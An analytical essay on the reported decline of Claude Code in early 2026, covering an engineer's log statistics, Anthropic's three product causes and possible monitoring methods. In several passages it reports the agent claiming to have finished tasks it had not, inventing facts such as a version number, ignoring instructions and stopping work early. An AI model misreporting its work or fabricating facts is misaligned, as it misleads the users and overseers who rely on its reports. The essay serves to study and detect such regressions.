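From February, some users found that the agent had become careless. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint in Claude Code's public issue tracker on April 2. She wrote that Claude ignored instructions, suggested wrong fixes and claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that Claude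 "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". According to TechRadar, she also said that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

Her complaint drew more attention than most because it included an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1.

### One engineer's logs

Laurenzo published the analysis, but the logs probably came from Ben Vanik, an engineer who works with her. He posted the same text on GitHub as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) and introduces it as based on his own data. The figures therefore seem to describe one person's work on four projects, and the similar experiences of Laurenzo's team are anecdotal.

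Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis. It divided the logs into periods:

| | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 72 (6.2%) | 3,476 (24.2%) | 5,028 (33.7%) |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the earliest period, the agent typically read the file it was about to change, looked at related files and tests, and then made a precise edit. Later it often edited without reading first. In some cases it inserted new code between a function and the comment that described it. An edit like that causes no error, so a skipped read can go unnoticed.

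The analysis contains mistakes that a careful reader would have caught. Vanik had written a script that stopped the agent from ending its work early with phrases such as "good stopping point". Claude reports that the script intervened 173 times after March 8, but the listed categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. Claude also treats the absence of interventions before March 8 as evidence that the agent had never behaved this way. However, Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script may not have existed before that date, in which case it could not have recorded earlier cases.

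### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, answered on April 6 and posted the same reply on the forum Hacker News under the username bcherny. The analysis had linked the decline to a change in early March, when Claude Code stopped showing the model's thinking, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Cherny said this change affects only the display and doesn't reduce the thinking.

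Claude's own estimates support him on this point. Each block of thinking carries a signature, and in 7,146 blocks with visible text, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the thinking. Claude used this relationship to estimate the length of hidden thinking. The estimated median was about 2,200 characters until February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 after Anthropic had hidden all of the thinking. If the estimates are right, thinking did get much shorter, but this happened before Anthropic hid it.

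Cherny named two changes that could have shortened the model's thinking. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think instead of having a fixed budget. On March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account), the default effort level fell to medium. Cherny thought the complaint was mainly about this default, which users could raise themselves.

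Later in the discussion, Cherny described a more specific problem after reading five transcripts from another user, whose requests all used high effort. The agent had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. The user tried this and still got poor results, so adaptive thinking may not have been the whole cause.

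### The three changes Anthropic found

Anthropic published a fuller explanation on April 23. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | Live | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | 15 |
| Length limit in the prompt | April 16 to April 20 | 4 |

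Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that effort also affects how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets before checking in with the user. She recommends a higher level if the agent skipped a file or didn't run the tests. A lower default could therefore plausibly have led to fewer reads before each edit.

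The bug came from an attempt to make old sessions faster to resume. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that the reasons for its previous edits stay in context. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the older reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The agent kept working, but with less and less information about why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

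Anthropic instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. It added this length limit because the new Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot.

### Why Anthropic's tests didn't stop the changes

Anthropic had a different problem with each change. When it lowered the effort level, its tests showed that medium effort scored slightly worse than high effort. Anthropic accepted the lower scores in exchange for much shorter waiting times, but it underestimated how much users would mind and later called this the wrong tradeoff.

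Anthropic did not catch the bug in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test or its own use of the product. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test without such a pause could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

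Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression from the length limit. During the investigation, Anthropic ran more ablations, removing individual lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. It also used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation. Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 70% of tasks and the drop was three percentage points. Reliably detecting that drop would take about 3,760 runs per version, by the formula for comparing two rates. A smaller evaluation could easily have missed the drop, or shown a drop by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic ran several evaluations and reports a drop in only one.

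The changes also reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Cherny answered "a mix of evals and vibes" when a Hacker News user asked how the team handles regressions.

### Could the decline be due to chance?

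The share of edits to files not recently read rose by 27.5 percentage points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. If 72 edits were 6.2% of the total, the earliest period contained about 1,160 edits, and the same calculation gives about 14,900 for the period from March 8. The standard error of the rise, calculated from each period's own rate, is about 0.8 points, so the rise is about 34 standard errors.

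That calculation treats every edit as independent, although edits in the same session usually resemble each other. If they came in blocks of 20 and all the edits in a block were alike, the standard error would be √20 times as large, or about 3.6 points, and the rise would still be more than seven standard errors.

### What else changed

Ruling out chance doesn't identify the cause. Something other than the product may have changed at the same time and affected the same numbers, which statisticians call confounding. The weekly figures give several reasons to suspect it:

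| Week beginning | File reads per edit |
|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 |
| February 2 | 6.3 |
| February 9 | 5.2 |
| February 16 | 2.8 |
| February 23 | 3.2 |
| March 2 | 2.5 |
| March 9 | 2.2 |
| March 16 | 1.7 |
| March 23 | 2.0 |
| March 30 | 1.6 |

The ratio had fallen from 6.3 to 2.8 by mid-February, more than two weeks before the first change on Anthropic's list, so most of the decline happened too early for any of Anthropic's three causes to explain it. The bug and the length limit came too late to affect the comparison between periods, which ends on March 23. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* nevertheless finds that Laurenzo's reported symptoms align closely with the three causes.

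Even the lower default effort may not have affected these logs. In the Hacker News thread with bcherny's reply, a user named noxa wrote that he had used maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. Noxa claims to have written the analysis and is probably Vanik. If he used these settings throughout, neither of the changes Cherny suggested can explain the decline, but he doesn't say when he chose them.

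The baseline is also unstable. The ratio fell from 21.8 to 5.2 within the supposedly good period, a larger relative drop than the later fall from 6.6 to 2.0. The 21.8 figure covers at most three days, because the logs begin on Friday, January 30. Opus 4.6 also launched during this period, so the baseline probably mixes runs of two models. Comparing parts of the baseline with each other would have revealed the problem before anyone compared it with March.

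Older logs might have shown which ratio was normal, but Vanik had lost most of his from January. Willison (2025) had warned that Claude Code deletes session logs after 30 days by default, which may explain the loss.

Vanik's work changed as well. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, he moved to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. An engineer might read a lot when starting on unfamiliar code and less once the work is under way, and an agent's ratio could also fall for that reason.

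Usage grew about fivefold, and most of the growth came in the same weeks as the fall in reads per edit. This estimate is based on the number of edits and their share of all tool calls, which imply about 1,200 tool calls a day until February 12, 4,700 a day until March 7, and 6,100 a day after that. Claude reports that API requests rose eightyfold between February and March, but that can't be right, because its February count has only 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts, and every prompt needs at least one request.

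The ratio can also fall without the agent reading less. Reads went from 46.5% of all tool calls to 31.0%, while edits went from 7.1% to 15.4%. If the share of edits had stayed at 7.1%, the ratio would have fallen only to about 4.4. Roughly two-thirds of the decline, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from additional edits. These could be careless corrections of earlier mistakes or ordinary work on tasks that needed more editing.

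The rise in edits to files not recently read is more direct evidence of carelessness. But Claude doesn't define "recently", so the agent might have read some of these files much earlier in a long session. In March, 26% of API requests came from subagents, so the main agent may also have edited some files that a subagent had read and summarised.

The analysis also suggests that Anthropic gave the model less thinking when its servers were busy, but its hourly figures are not good evidence of this. After Anthropic hid the thinking, the highest hourly median of signature length was 8.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before. The highest value comes from an hour with only 13 blocks, and the next highest from an hour with 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is again about 2.6. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports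 that many users suspected a shortage of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies ever degrading its models intentionally.

### What each account explains

In one engineer's logged sessions, the agent behaved very differently in March than in early February. The engineer, Vanik, experienced this as a serious loss of quality. His rising rate of interruptions fits that, although an annoyed user may also interrupt sooner. The logs don't show how much of the difference came from the model, the harness or the work itself.

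Anthropic's account is stronger on causes, since its engineers could inspect the code and undo each change. Willison (2026) rightly concludes that the complaints reflected real problems with the harness. But Anthropic published no figures on how much each change affected reading or editing, and its list of changes begins on March 4, so it can't explain what happened in February.

Among the known product changes, the new model and adaptive thinking are the best candidates for explaining the mid-February fall, because they arrived a week earlier. The only evidence for this is timing, and the growth in Vanik's workload fits the dates about as well. Neither explains the even larger fall between the last days of January and the first full week of February.

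Independent measurements don't resolve the question. The chief executive of the security company TrustedSec said it had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan gives no details of the method. The same article reports that Veracode found security flaws in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This compares two models on one kind of fault, so it is weak evidence about whether Claude Code had stopped reading files.

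### Which methods would have raised an alarm

Counting edits to files not recently read would have detected the change earliest. Detecting a rise from 6.2% to 24.2% takes about 59 edits per period, or about 1,200 if edits again come in blocks of 20. The baseline had almost 1,200, and from February 13 Vanik's agents made more than 600 edits a day. A daily script using only the logs on Vanik's own computer could have reported the change by about February 20, six weeks before Laurenzo's complaint.

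A precedence rule, "read a file before editing it", would have provided the same signal. The agent followed it for almost 94% of edits in the baseline, so a miner that required 90% confidence would have found it.

An alarm in February would not have explained the cause. To find it, Vanik could have saved a few dozen tasks with the exact state of the code, then run them again with different effort levels and with adaptive thinking on and off. Using the same tasks would have removed the effect of his new projects. But he couldn't restore an old version of the software on Anthropic's servers, so he couldn't have tested for some causes.

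Anthropic could have compared the old and new versions directly. It could also have averaged reads per edit across many users, so that one engineer's change of project would hardly affect the result. Anthropic already collected some of the necessary data, since Cherny could see the effort level of each request in the company's telemetry.

Running the same tasks at high and medium effort before the default was lowered on March 4 would probably have shown fewer file reads at medium effort. That might have helped the decision makers, because a hypothetical one-third drop in file reads is easier to judge than a slightly lower test score. They would still have had to decide whether the shorter wait was worth it.

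Detecting the bug required a different kind of test. A tester could have left a session idle for an hour, continued it for several turns and counted the blocks of earlier reasoning in each request. The number should have grown again after the pause, but the bug kept it at one. One run would have been enough on a version where the display experiment didn't suppress the bug. The tester would have needed the requests themselves, because a list of tool calls doesn't show which earlier reasoning is missing.

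The same bug also made every later request miss the cache, which reduces the computation needed for repeated text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. With a chart of cache misses in resumed sessions, Anthropic could have noticed the problem soon after March 26, even if nobody there had thought to check the reasoning.

The length limit is the hardest case for these methods because the change was meant to shorten messages. Comparing messages with and without the limit could have shown which explanations or warnings had disappeared, but not whether the code had got worse. Detecting worse code required the larger evaluation that Anthropic ran later.

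### Changes after April

Anthropic restored high effort as the default and set an even higher level for Opus 4.7. It also announced several changes to how it tests and releases Claude Code:

- More of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and ablations will continue.
- Changes that might make the agent less capable will get a longer trial period and a gradual release.
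- Automated code review will have access to more of the related code.

Some evidence supports the last measure. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic gave it the code changes responsible and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't. The test covered one known bug, so it doesn't show how many others the reviewer would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

The list doesn't include monitoring of behaviours such as reads per edit. Claude had proposed something similar in its analysis, a count across all users of how often the agent tries to stop too early. Broader evaluations will catch more of the losses that lower a score, but an agent could read less, still complete the test tasks and pass.

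Removing a faulty instruction may also leave related ones in place. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced the revert.

There is little sign that Anthropic was faster at catching regressions by April 2026 than it had been in 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes a status report that dates one of them from August 5 to September 4 (30 days) and another from August 26 to September 5 (10 days). In 2026, the lower default effort lasted 34 days and the reasoning bug lasted 15.

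The length limit lasted four days, but Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the limit, so the four days aren't a fair measure of how quickly its routine tests detect problems. Neither postmortem covers a regression that began after the new safeguards, and it is still unclear whether those safeguards shorten the delay.
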